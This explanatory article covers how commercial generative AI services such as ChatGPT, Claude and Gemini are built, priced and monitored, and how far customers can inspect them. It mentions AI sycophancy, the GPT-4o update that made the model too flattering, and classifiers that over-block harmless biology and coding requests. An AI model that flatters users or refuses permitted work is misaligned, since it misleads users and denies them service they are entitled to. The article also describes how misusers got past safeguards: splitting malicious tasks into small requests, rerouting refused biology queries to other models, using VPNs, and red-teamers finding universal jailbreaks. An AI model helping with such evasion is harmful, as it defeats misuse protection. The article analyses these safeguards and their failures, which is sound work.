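# Safety and transparency of subscription-based commercial generative AI services

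## How a hosted AI service is built and sold

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Most people use it as a hosted service, which runs on the provider's computers and is reached over the internet. The best-known text services are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. OpenAI said in August 2026 that a billion people used ChatGPT each week.

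Each service runs on a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that a developer has tuned on huge quantities of text and other data. Some developers publish the parameters, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run these open-weight models privately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameters of their leading models and instead sell access to them. Customers buy access by choosing a plan, which sets the price, models, limits and terms.

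### From the message to the answer

Suppose a biology student on ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan asks why some strains of flu spread faster than others. In the seconds before the reply starts to appear, the request passes through several layers of software, most of which OpenAI can change on its own and at short notice. The order of these layers varies between services, and some run at the same time.

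The service usually checks the account first. It looks up the student's plan, the remaining allowance and any restrictions the provider has placed on the account. It may also estimate the student's age. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a system that predicts whether a user is under 18 from the stated age, the age of the account, the usual times of use and the general topics the user discusses. Providers may also require verification. Anthropic's $200 Ultra plan has no five-hour usage limit, but according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), some newer accounts keep the limit until they complete verification, a measure against fraud and abuse. Under verified access, a provider gives identified, approved customers a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI, for example, requires approval for its Daybreak cybersecurity models and its Rosalind models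 for life-science research. The provider sets all these rules and can change them quickly. The student sees the plan and, in most cases, when a spent allowance resets.

Next the service places text, called the system prompt, before the question. It covers matters such as tone, available tools and topics that need care, and the service may add notes from earlier chats or preferences the student has entered. The provider writes most of it, though Anthropic lets Team and Enterprise customers set instructions for a whole organisation. Because the system prompt is ordinary text, edits need no retraining and can take effect within minutes. Users can see their own preferences but usually not the rest of the prompt.

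A router is software that decides which model answers. ChatGPT once did much of this without showing users. Somatirtha, a writer for Analytics Insight who cites Wired, described how it sent complex or sensitive prompts to a slower "Thinking" model until OpenAI ended the practice for its two cheapest plans, Free and Go. By mid-2026, OpenAI let paying users turn automatic switching on or off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the current arrangement, which relies more on users choosing a model from a menu. ChatGPT may still switch to another available model when the student reaches a limit. On the $200 Pro plan, it moves from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at medium effort once the weekly allowance runs out.

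The model then processes text as tokens, which are pieces often shorter than a word, and produces its answer one token at a time. Developers take weeks or months to train a new model, and they usually report the tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. Training also shapes tendencies such as sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. A provider can change which model answers customers far more quickly than it can train a new one. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to paid plans in October 2026, customers whose menu was set to "Latest" moved to it automatically, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept that model.

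Even a careful reader can struggle to tell which model is in use on a given day. For the Free plan's default, TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 Instant on 13 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) listed GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, and OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Luna in late November. Gradual rollouts may explain part of the mismatch. The model could also change while its name stays the same, and the student's screen would not show it. This could happen through model substitution, which means serving a different or cheaper model than the one the provider names to the customer, or through quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to cut running costs, sometimes at lower quality.

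The student can choose the reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers, from the levels OpenAI includes in each plan. Subscribers to Plus can choose Instant, Medium or High, and Pro subscribers also get Extra High and a separate Pro level. Free and Go users have a single Think button. Much of the extra work is hidden reasoning, which the customer may pay for but sees only in summary or not at all.

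A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that runs alongside the model and checks requests or answers for dangerous content. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 models may refuse some higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests or put them through additional checks, and that these safeguards occasionally affect legitimate requests. For example, a classifier could wrongly flag a student's harmless question about flu, an error engineers call a false positive. The classifier can then block the answer, or the service can pass the request to a less capable model, known as a fallback. The provider sets the threshold for flagging content and can adjust it at any time. Customers see the result, sometimes with a notice, but not the threshold.

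Finally, the service logs the exchange. It saves the chat for the student, records usage against the plan's limits, and keeps material that the provider may inspect for misuse or use to train later models. The provider sets the retention rules and can change them by revising its terms. Individuals can usually opt out of training. Finer control costs more. Anthropic, for example, offers audit logs and custom retention periods on its Enterprise plan but not on the smaller Team plan. The student can see the chat history and a usage meter, but not the provider's internal records.

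### The app, the API and products built on it

All of this happened in OpenAI's own app, where the company controls nearly every stage. Developers can also use a model through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to it. A developer who uses the API chooses the model, writes the system prompt, sets the reasoning effort and designs the interface. The provider still runs the model and any checks and logs it applies to API traffic. App subscriptions and API access are normally sold separately. Anthropic's $20 Claude Pro plan includes no API use, although the company has begun to give its Max and Ultra subscribers $100 and $200 a month in API credits.

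Many people use a model through another company's product built on the API, sometimes without an account at the provider, so the model's developer may have no contact with them. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (Center for American Progress, 2024) gives the example of My AI, a text chatbot in the Snapchat app that ran on OpenAI's technology at the time. Someone who got a harmful answer in ChatGPT could report it directly to OpenAI, but a report made in My AI went to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require the company to forward it.

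Images, audio and code reach customers in much the same ways, though the unit of sale differs. ChatGPT makes images with GPT-Image-2.0, and Enterprise customers on token-based contracts pay OpenAI for the text and images they put in and the images they get back. For ChatGPT Voice, the same customers pay five cents per connected minute, plus tokens for the model behind the conversation. Programmers can use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by signing in with a ChatGPT account, which applies their plan's rates and allowances, or by entering an API key, which applies API prices. Any surcharge on very long inputs applies only to those using an API key.

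### Three ways of charging

The simplest arrangement is a flat monthly fee for an allowance of use. Anthropic measures use of Claude's paid plans over a week and, for most accounts, over five-hour windows as well. Google measures computing effort, so a complex prompt in a long chat uses more of the allowance than a quick question. Providers tend to state one plan's allowance as a multiple of another's. Claude Max, for example, gives five times as much as Claude Pro. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes exact limits. Customers who run out can wait, change plan or, for some features, buy credits.

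At the end of November 2026 individuals in the United States could choose among these plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Main models | Limits | Adverts | Chats used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free; Go | $0; $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text; caps on files, images and voice | In some countries | Free: yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 or GPT-6 Sol, up to High effort | Caps on thinking levels | None | Yes, unless the user opts out |
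| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | As Plus, with Extra High effort and GPT-6 Pro | Larger allowances; weekly cap on GPT-6 Pro | None | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet, Haiku | Five-hour and weekly caps, sizes not given | None listed | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Adds Opus; Fable only with credits | Larger five-hour and weekly caps | None listed | Yes, unless the user opts out |
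| Claude Max; Ultra | $100; $200 | Adds Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | 5 or 10 times Pro's weekly allowance | None listed | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Gemini Free | $0 | Flash-Lite | Basic allowance | None listed | Not stated in plan list |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Flash | Twice Free | None listed | Not stated in plan list |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Adds Gemini 4 Argon | 4 times Free | None listed | Not stated in plan list |
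| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Adds Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 or 20 times AI Pro | None listed | Not stated in plan list |

Business plans have different training defaults. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI does not train on Business and Enterprise data unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic applies the same default to Team and Enterprise. A standard Claude Team seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, so an employer can get the stricter default for about the price of an individual plan. Google's plan list does not include training terms for the Gemini app, but Google states that it uses customers' content from the free level of AI Studio, its developer tool, to improve its products.

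These terms change often. Anthropic included its strongest public model, Fable 5, in the Pro plan as a promotion until 19 July 2026. Pro subscribers then received a single $100 credit, after which they had to pay API prices for the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. On 29 September, OpenAI emailed some subscribers to its $200 plan to announce a smaller allowance. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* confirms that the company later cancelled the cut. Anthropic reserves the right to change prices and plans at its discretion, and does not guarantee uninterrupted service.

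Charging per token is the norm for the API, and OpenAI now also uses it in some Enterprise contracts. The bill for one request is:

cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Input covers everything the model receives, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. Cached input is text that the service has recently processed and can reuse at a discount. In October 2026 the Enterprise rates for GPT-6 Sol were $2 per million input tokens, 20 cents for cached input and $10 for output. If the flu question came to 2,000 input tokens, with nothing cached, and the answer to 1,000 output tokens, the charge would be 1.4 cents. Higher reasoning effort uses more tokens at the same rates. With another 9,000 tokens of reasoning, billed as output, the same question would cost 10.4 cents. On GPT-6 Pro, where the rates were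 $10 for input and $50 for output, the same number of tokens would cost 52 cents.

The third source of money is advertising. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. A system separate from the chat model picks each advert by its relevance and the advertiser's bid. It uses the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, past chats and saved memories. The advert is labelled and appears below the answer. OpenAI states that adverts do not influence answers, that advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks, and that adverts do not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Free users can switch adverts off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

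The three methods often overlap. A Go subscriber pays $8 a month and may still see adverts, and a Claude Pro subscriber who wants Fable pays for credits on top of the monthly fee.

Supporters of hosted AI argue that keeping the model on the provider's own computers makes it safer, because the provider can watch for misuse, correct faults and immediately withdraw a dangerous product. Critics argue that this control also puts customers at risk, because the provider can change, weaken or restrict the service they pay for, and they have little means of finding out.

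## The case that selling hosted access makes AI safer

The safety argument for hosted access is as old as the business of selling it. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, then its most capable text model, through an API. It had published the parameters of its previous model, GPT-2, but did not publish GPT-3's.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models through an API instead of publishing them. Sales would help pay for its research. The models cost so much to run that few organisations apart from large companies could have used a published copy. Finally, the company wrote that because it was hard to predict what people would do with the models, "it feels inherently safer to release them via an API". It could widen access gradually and withdraw it from anyone who caused harm, whereas nobody can recall a published model.

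At first OpenAI used this control heavily. Developers had to pass a review before launching a product, and reviewers asked who would use it and how risky and open-ended it was. They worried most about tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. The company promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to find and shut out several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If it had published those models, the hackers could have run them on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them. OpenAI also expected the most advanced capabilities of the time to spread widely eventually, so hosting mainly allows time to prepare.

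Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) turned these reasons into a general theory. Under structured access, people can use a model as a tool but never get the information needed to copy or alter it. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that make DNA to order and screen each order for danger. The provider needs controls on use, such as who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls on modification and copying, because anyone who holds the parameters can retrain the model to remove its safety features.

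Microsoft researchers tried to limit the harm from DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies, by releasing it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the model's full capabilities. Shevlane argues that with technical knowledge of this kind, "there exists no sweet spot" at which people know enough to do good but too little to do harm. The publisher also can't take the knowledge back or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

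A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, limit risky features to certain users and close an abuser's account. It can also correct the model after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

One objection is that hosted access concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. Publishing a model lets each user run it but gives them no say over what others do with it. The less powerful would not necessarily gain most from publication either, since an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss. This is a good answer to the claim that hosting must put companies in charge, but it is less reassuring about a service whose provider still writes most of the rules.

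Even a well-governed host can protect people only if it detects the harm and wants to act on it.

### How a provider builds and revises a safety classifier

Detection usually starts with safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company first writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework, but not with making the chemicals that an international weapons treaty controls most tightly. The developers use these rules to generate artificial examples, train the classifier on them, and then test it against jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

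The hard part is deciding which requests to block, and Anthropic has given an unusually full account of how it changed one such limit. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biology tasks and, in the company's assessment, could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the service passed it to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. Users could see when this happened, which is not true of every safeguard.

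Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with harmless questions, but the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, including from customers with no interest in biology. Over the following weeks, its staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous content.

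The new version, announced on 7 August 2026, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms and help with coursework far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development. In these fields, good and bad purposes can require the same work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. As a safety margin, Anthropic also knowingly blocks requests close to the dangerous topics that are very likely harmless.

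The 85% figure counts fallbacks, so it doesn't measure whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often than the old one. Anthropic reports only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses. Revisions also don't always favour the customer. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

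### Why rare harm causes so many false alarms

Even an excellent classifier will be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 102 is correct. Catching the one harmful request that got through would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to reduce the false-positive rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000.

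Checking twice achieves the same result with fewer resources. If a second classifier dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 99% of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and 98 true ones remain. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may flag a virologist's harmless question.

Anthropic uses a design of this kind. A check that needs very little computation monitors the model's internal calculations during every exchange. If an exchange looks suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the question and answer together. The company's first classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer system wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation. Across 10 million harmless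 requests, the first classifiers would cause roughly 38,000 additional refusals, and the newer system would wrongly refuse about 5,000.

Borderline cases are much harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model that the company treated as a possible aid to serious cyberattacks. One classifier picks out exchanges about cybersecurity, and a second model reasons about how dangerous they are. OpenAI tested the second model on examples chosen for their difficulty, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. It caught 88.8% of the dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. For users' prompts, the figures were 77.8% and 37.1%. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to catch more of the dangerous exchanges. These rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic, where the mix and difficulty of requests are different.

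Whether 10,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on how the provider responds, since a customer wrongly sent to a fallback gets a weaker answer but one wrongly banned loses the service. OpenAI can send a risky request to a less capable model immediately but take longer to judge the account, using repeated strikes and, for some high-risk cases, human review. Someone running a published model at home leaves no such record with the developer. Still, an account's history can mislead, because false alarms repeatedly affect the same people, such as the security researchers whom companies pay to break into their systems, which is one reason OpenAI offers them verified access.

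### What the misuse reports show

Providers close many accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The sixteenfold rise is hard to interpret because it could come from more customers, more fake accounts or better detection. The categories may also have changed, since the 2025 page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 page adds breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on where Anthropic sells.

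Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. That percentage doesn't measure the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appealed, and a fraudster with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to.

A company that hosts its model can block a dangerous request and investigate where it came from, which it can't do when people run a published model themselves. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The work aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer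 it. The company closed the accounts and shared its findings with other AI developers and governments.

The operator was back within days. The platform's developer also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

Other cases in the same collection show how harm gets past a host:

- An Iranian developer of spying software met refusals on nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but had more success after splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.
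- A dating-app company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the fraud was invisible from inside any one of them.
- A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

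A case of bird-flu research is more ambiguous. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, about adapting the virus to mammals. Anthropic argues that the help was mostly clerical because its classifiers had kept the researcher away from the stronger models. This benefit of controlling access depends on the older models staying weak enough to be safe. In two further cases, on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concluded that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" and that the provider also needs to know who its customers are.

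OpenAI has reported similar cases. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. In June 2026 it described two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that produced posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found that most of the posts attracted little or no attention. The users had got round OpenAI's block on China with VPNs, which disguise a computer's location.

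The next month OpenAI reported banning a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, so OpenAI's own monitoring had apparently not been enough to start it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that criminals may use several models at different stages of their work. Outside help matters because each provider sees only its own part of an operation.

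We can't tell from these reports what share of misuse the providers catch. Forty networks could be 90% of the total or 10% of it. The published cases also aren't a fair sample. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". In a separate study of cyberattacks, Anthropic examined only the 832 banned accounts it knew enough about.

Deliberate attacks on the safeguards give some idea of what gets through. OpenAI reports that testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor it built for GPT-5.3-Codex and found six universal jailbreaks, which worked on every request in a test set, and 132 dangerous exchanges that the monitor had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts against its newer classifiers over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability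 but no universal jailbreak. The two companies were guarding against different dangers, so these results can't show whose safeguards are better. They suggest that skilled and patient attackers can get past at least some of these systems, and that a host needs its other ways of finding them.

### Why safety can pay

A provider that detects harm may not act on it, because banning a customer loses revenue and safety training costs money. The safety case for hosted access therefore partly depends on whether providers have a commercial reason to act.

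Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to argue that AI providers have a market incentive to invest in safety. In the model, one provider sells an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays the fine or suffers the damage to its reputation, and the provider has no direct loss.

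The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, the agencies add whatever training they want, and finally they compete for customers. Each agency's cost per sale is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the agency's own, both measured in training examples. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, makes the provider's general examples count for less than the agency's specialised ones. The term *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the extra cost that training can reduce, and *β* sets how quickly that extra cost falls as training increases.

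When the provider trains the model more, the agencies' costs fall. The model is then worth more to them, so the provider can bargain for a higher fee. This means the provider can profit from safety even though it never pays for an accident. One round of training also serves every customer, so the provider has more reason to invest in training when it has more customers.

However, the provider keeps only part of the gain. If it can bargain for half, training that costs $700,000 and is worth $1 million to the agencies would bring it only $500,000. It won't do the training, even though the provider and the agencies together would gain $300,000. In Tsoy's model, the provider also invests more when businesses pay a fixed subscription on top of the running costs than when it takes its profit on each token. A markup on each token makes every sale more expensive for the agency, which then sells less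 and has less profit to share.

Competition pushes the agencies the other way. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and also helps it take sales from its rivals. The rivals' losses don't discourage it, although they would count if the agencies were trying to maximise their combined profit. Each agency therefore has a stronger incentive to invest than the industry as a whole, by a factor of:

(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

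where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their services are. With five agencies and a *γ* of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, the agencies aim for roughly one and a half times as much safety training as would maximise their joint profit.

More competition does not always bring more safety. Tsoy compares competing firms with firms that coordinate, which doesn't show what happens when another competitor enters. Extra competitors reduce each agency's sales, so each agency benefits less from lower costs and aims for less safety. Total investment can fall unless the provider makes up the difference.

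The result also depends on generous assumptions. Tsoy assumes that the agencies are all alike and that none can use AI to drive the others out of business. There is also only one provider, so no rival can undercut it with a cheaper, less careful model. Safety training is assumed never to make the AI less useful, whereas Fable 5's first biology classifier made the model almost useless to biologists. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for having such a classifier. The central measure of welfare doesn't count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

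The most important assumption is that the businesses paying for the AI model also bear the losses from its accidents. This is plausible for a travel agency with a rude or careless chatbot. It doesn't hold for the Cambodian scammers, whose victims had no relationship with OpenAI and no influence over its fees. A provider that closes a scammer's account may lose a paying customer to protect someone who isn't one, so it needs a motive from outside this economic model, such as the law or its own reputation.

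## The case that customers are sold a service they cannot inspect

Tsoy's argument that safety is profitable holds only if buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Critics of hosted AI argue that most can't. A subscriber sees the answers, the price and a usage meter, while the provider chooses the tests, knows the results and can change the product after the customer has paid.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares what developers report about their own models with what outsiders find. Developers reported least where bad results could hurt their reputation or attract regulators, and their reporting scored close to zero on environmental effects, privacy and labour. Some of the gaps have more ordinary causes. For example, one developer told the researchers that meaningful tests don't exist for most kinds of social impact.

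Outside testers fill some of these gaps, but they can examine an unreleased model only if the company lets them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an interviewee warns that testers who depend on companies to grant access voluntarily "have to stay on their good side".

### Why economists call this a credence good

Buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them before paying and wine by drinking it, but they may be unable to judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives car repair as an example. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

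A dishonest mechanic can do too little to fix the car (undertreatment), replace parts that were fine (overtreatment) or bill for work they never did (overcharging). The provider of a hosted AI service has similar opportunities. It could undertreat a difficult legal question by giving it to a weak model, or overtreat an easy one by using thousands of billed tokens on reasoning.

Providers that charge by the token can overcharge because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could report four and double the charge for the same word. The customer sees only the text, so they can't detect the fraud or prove it. The example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that any company does this.

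Bad answers can be as hard to spot as padded bills. Zhang, Li and Bao point out in *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) that a fluent answer may contain invented references, and that a program may work until it meets an unusual case. Some outputs are easier to judge, since a programmer can run tests and anyone can decide whether they like a poem. The problem is worst when people ask about something they don't understand, such as a medical symptom or a contract, and a mistake can have serious consequences.

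Some sellers of credence goods exploit their customers. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss study in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested what protects customers in a laboratory market with 936 participants. In each of 16 rounds, customers had either a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. The seller knew, chose a cheap or an expensive treatment, and then chose which of the two to bill for. Without any rules, 53% of the customers who needed the expensive treatment got the cheap one, and customers and sellers achieved only 18% of the possible gains from trade.

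A liability rule, which forced sellers to provide a treatment that solved the problem, raised this to 84%. With a rule that the bill had to match the treatment, the figure was 16%, which was not a significant difference. Under this rule, customers knew which treatment they had received but not whether it was the one they needed. In theory the rule should have worked too, because sellers could have won customers' trust by setting prices that gave them the same profit on either treatment, but they did so only about 4% of the time.

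Competition didn't solve the problem either. When customers could choose between sellers, prices fell and trade increased, but undertreatment rose from 53% to 73% when neither rule was in place.

A laboratory market differs greatly from a ChatGPT subscription. Even with no rules, 27% of the sellers always provided the right treatment, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also cite evidence that German garages with more competitors nearby cheat less. Large AI companies have reputations to protect, and thousands of researchers test their models. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that disclosure alone will protect customers. Telling people which model answered them resembles the billing rule, which failed. Holding the provider responsible for a bad answer is closer to the rule that worked, but it would be hard to apply because even a good model sometimes makes mistakes, so a bad answer doesn't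 prove that the provider was careless.

Honest sellers suffer as well. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the economics of used cars, where buyers can't tell good cars from "lemons". Suppose half of all AI services are reliable and worth $30 a month, while the rest are worth $10. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay about $20. If a reliable service costs $22 to run, it will close, leaving only the poor ones.

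Zhang and colleagues show how this can happen even when a provider has honest evidence of quality. In their model, a provider can offer a more reliable but slower AI service. Everyone notices the delay, but only some customers can understand the evidence of reliability, such as an audit. On average, customers see this advantage:

perceived advantage = share who understand × value of reliability − cost of delay

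If reliability is worth $10 a month and the delay costs $3, the better service is worth $7 more. But if only 20% of customers understand the evidence, on average, customers will value it at $1 less. Competing providers may then all sell the unreliable version, even when society would gain if one offered a better service. Clearer test reports would help more customers understand the evidence. Liability would make poor quality more expensive for the provider, whether or not customers understood the evidence.

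### What the contracts promise

The providers' contracts put most of the liability on the customer. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, the French service Le Chat and the Chinese service DeepSeek. They analysed 21 documents, as they stood on 6 November 2025, from the position of a consumer in the European Union.

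For each service, two people separately worked through a list of 59 questions, such as whether the provider assures quality and who is liable for what the model produces. The pairs disagreed on 86 answers, including 57 where only one person had recorded anything. A team member with experience of legal terms went back to the documents with each pair and settled every disagreement.

None of the six contracts described the service's features or guaranteed its performance, stability or accuracy. All six disclaimed warranties, and under five of them the provider supplied the service "as is". The same terms applied to free and paying customers, so subscribers got no firmer promise of quality. The providers offered 30 days' notice of changes to the contract but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. Such changes could range from a new button to a different model.

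All six also made users solely responsible for both their requests and the model's answers. Under these terms, a user who asks for a logo and receives a close copy of another company's trademark is liable if that company complains, and may also lose their account. Yet the user wrote only the request, while the provider trained the model, wrote the system prompt and set the filters. None of the contracts explained how users could keep the answers within the rules.

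EU law lists as potentially unfair any clause that lets a seller change a product without a valid reason. Pandit and colleagues argue that several of the terms may be unfair under that law, but no court has ruled on their analysis. They acknowledge that such disclaimers are probably common in other industries. Most of the contracts also allow for local consumer law, which may give customers rights that the terms appear to exclude. The researchers didn't study adverts or system cards, where providers describe their products in more detail. ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat updated some of their terms or policies after the study, but a preliminary check suggested that several main problems remained.

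Providers can reasonably argue for a limit on their liability, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will answer every question correctly, and a company that paid for every mistake might refuse to let its model discuss medicine or law at all. This is a weaker reason for making customers liable for the provider's model.

### Reporting the harm that people actually meet

Critics propose two remedies. The first would let the provider keep the model on its own computers but require it to disclose more, and the second would give customers a copy of the model.

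The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for disclosure in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They asked how many people had used chatbots to diagnose an illness and how often the chatbots were wrong, and answered, "We don't know." Tests before launch can't settle such questions, because the harm depends on what people ask and what they do with the reply.

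One proposal is for AI companies to publish regular reports like those that social media platforms publish about harmful posts. Each company would define each type of harm, explain how it detects that harm, state how often the harm occurred and assess how well the safeguards worked. The reports would cover people who use AI to hurt others, people who trust bad advice, and harmful material that nobody requested. For example, Lensa, an app that makes portraits from selfies, produced nude images of women who hadn't asked for them.

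The misuse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish meet only part of this demand. Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million bans in six months measures the company's actions against users, not how many users received dangerous medical advice.

A company could estimate how often its service makes harmful mistakes by examining a random sample of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful mistake, a sample of 100,000 would include about 100 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a fifth. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that software could pick out the conversations about medicine, for example, and experts could judge the advice. Sampling suits common harms, but a sample of this size would probably miss something that happens once in 10 million conversations, such as serious help with a weapon.

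Companies have reasons to resist, since they would need to hire experts, cover many languages and publish figures that could embarrass them or help someone sue them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the whole purpose is to learn how well the companies are doing. A harder problem is that the provider would still choose the definitions and count its own failures. It would also have to let staff or contractors read some customers' conversations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more can't be enough, because many details are properly confidential and take expertise to interpret. This supports giving independent auditors access to material the public can't see, but it doesn't settle whether the law should require that access.

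### Two models that customers lost

Even a perfect report wouldn't let customers keep a product the provider had decided to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company brought the model back for paying subscribers.

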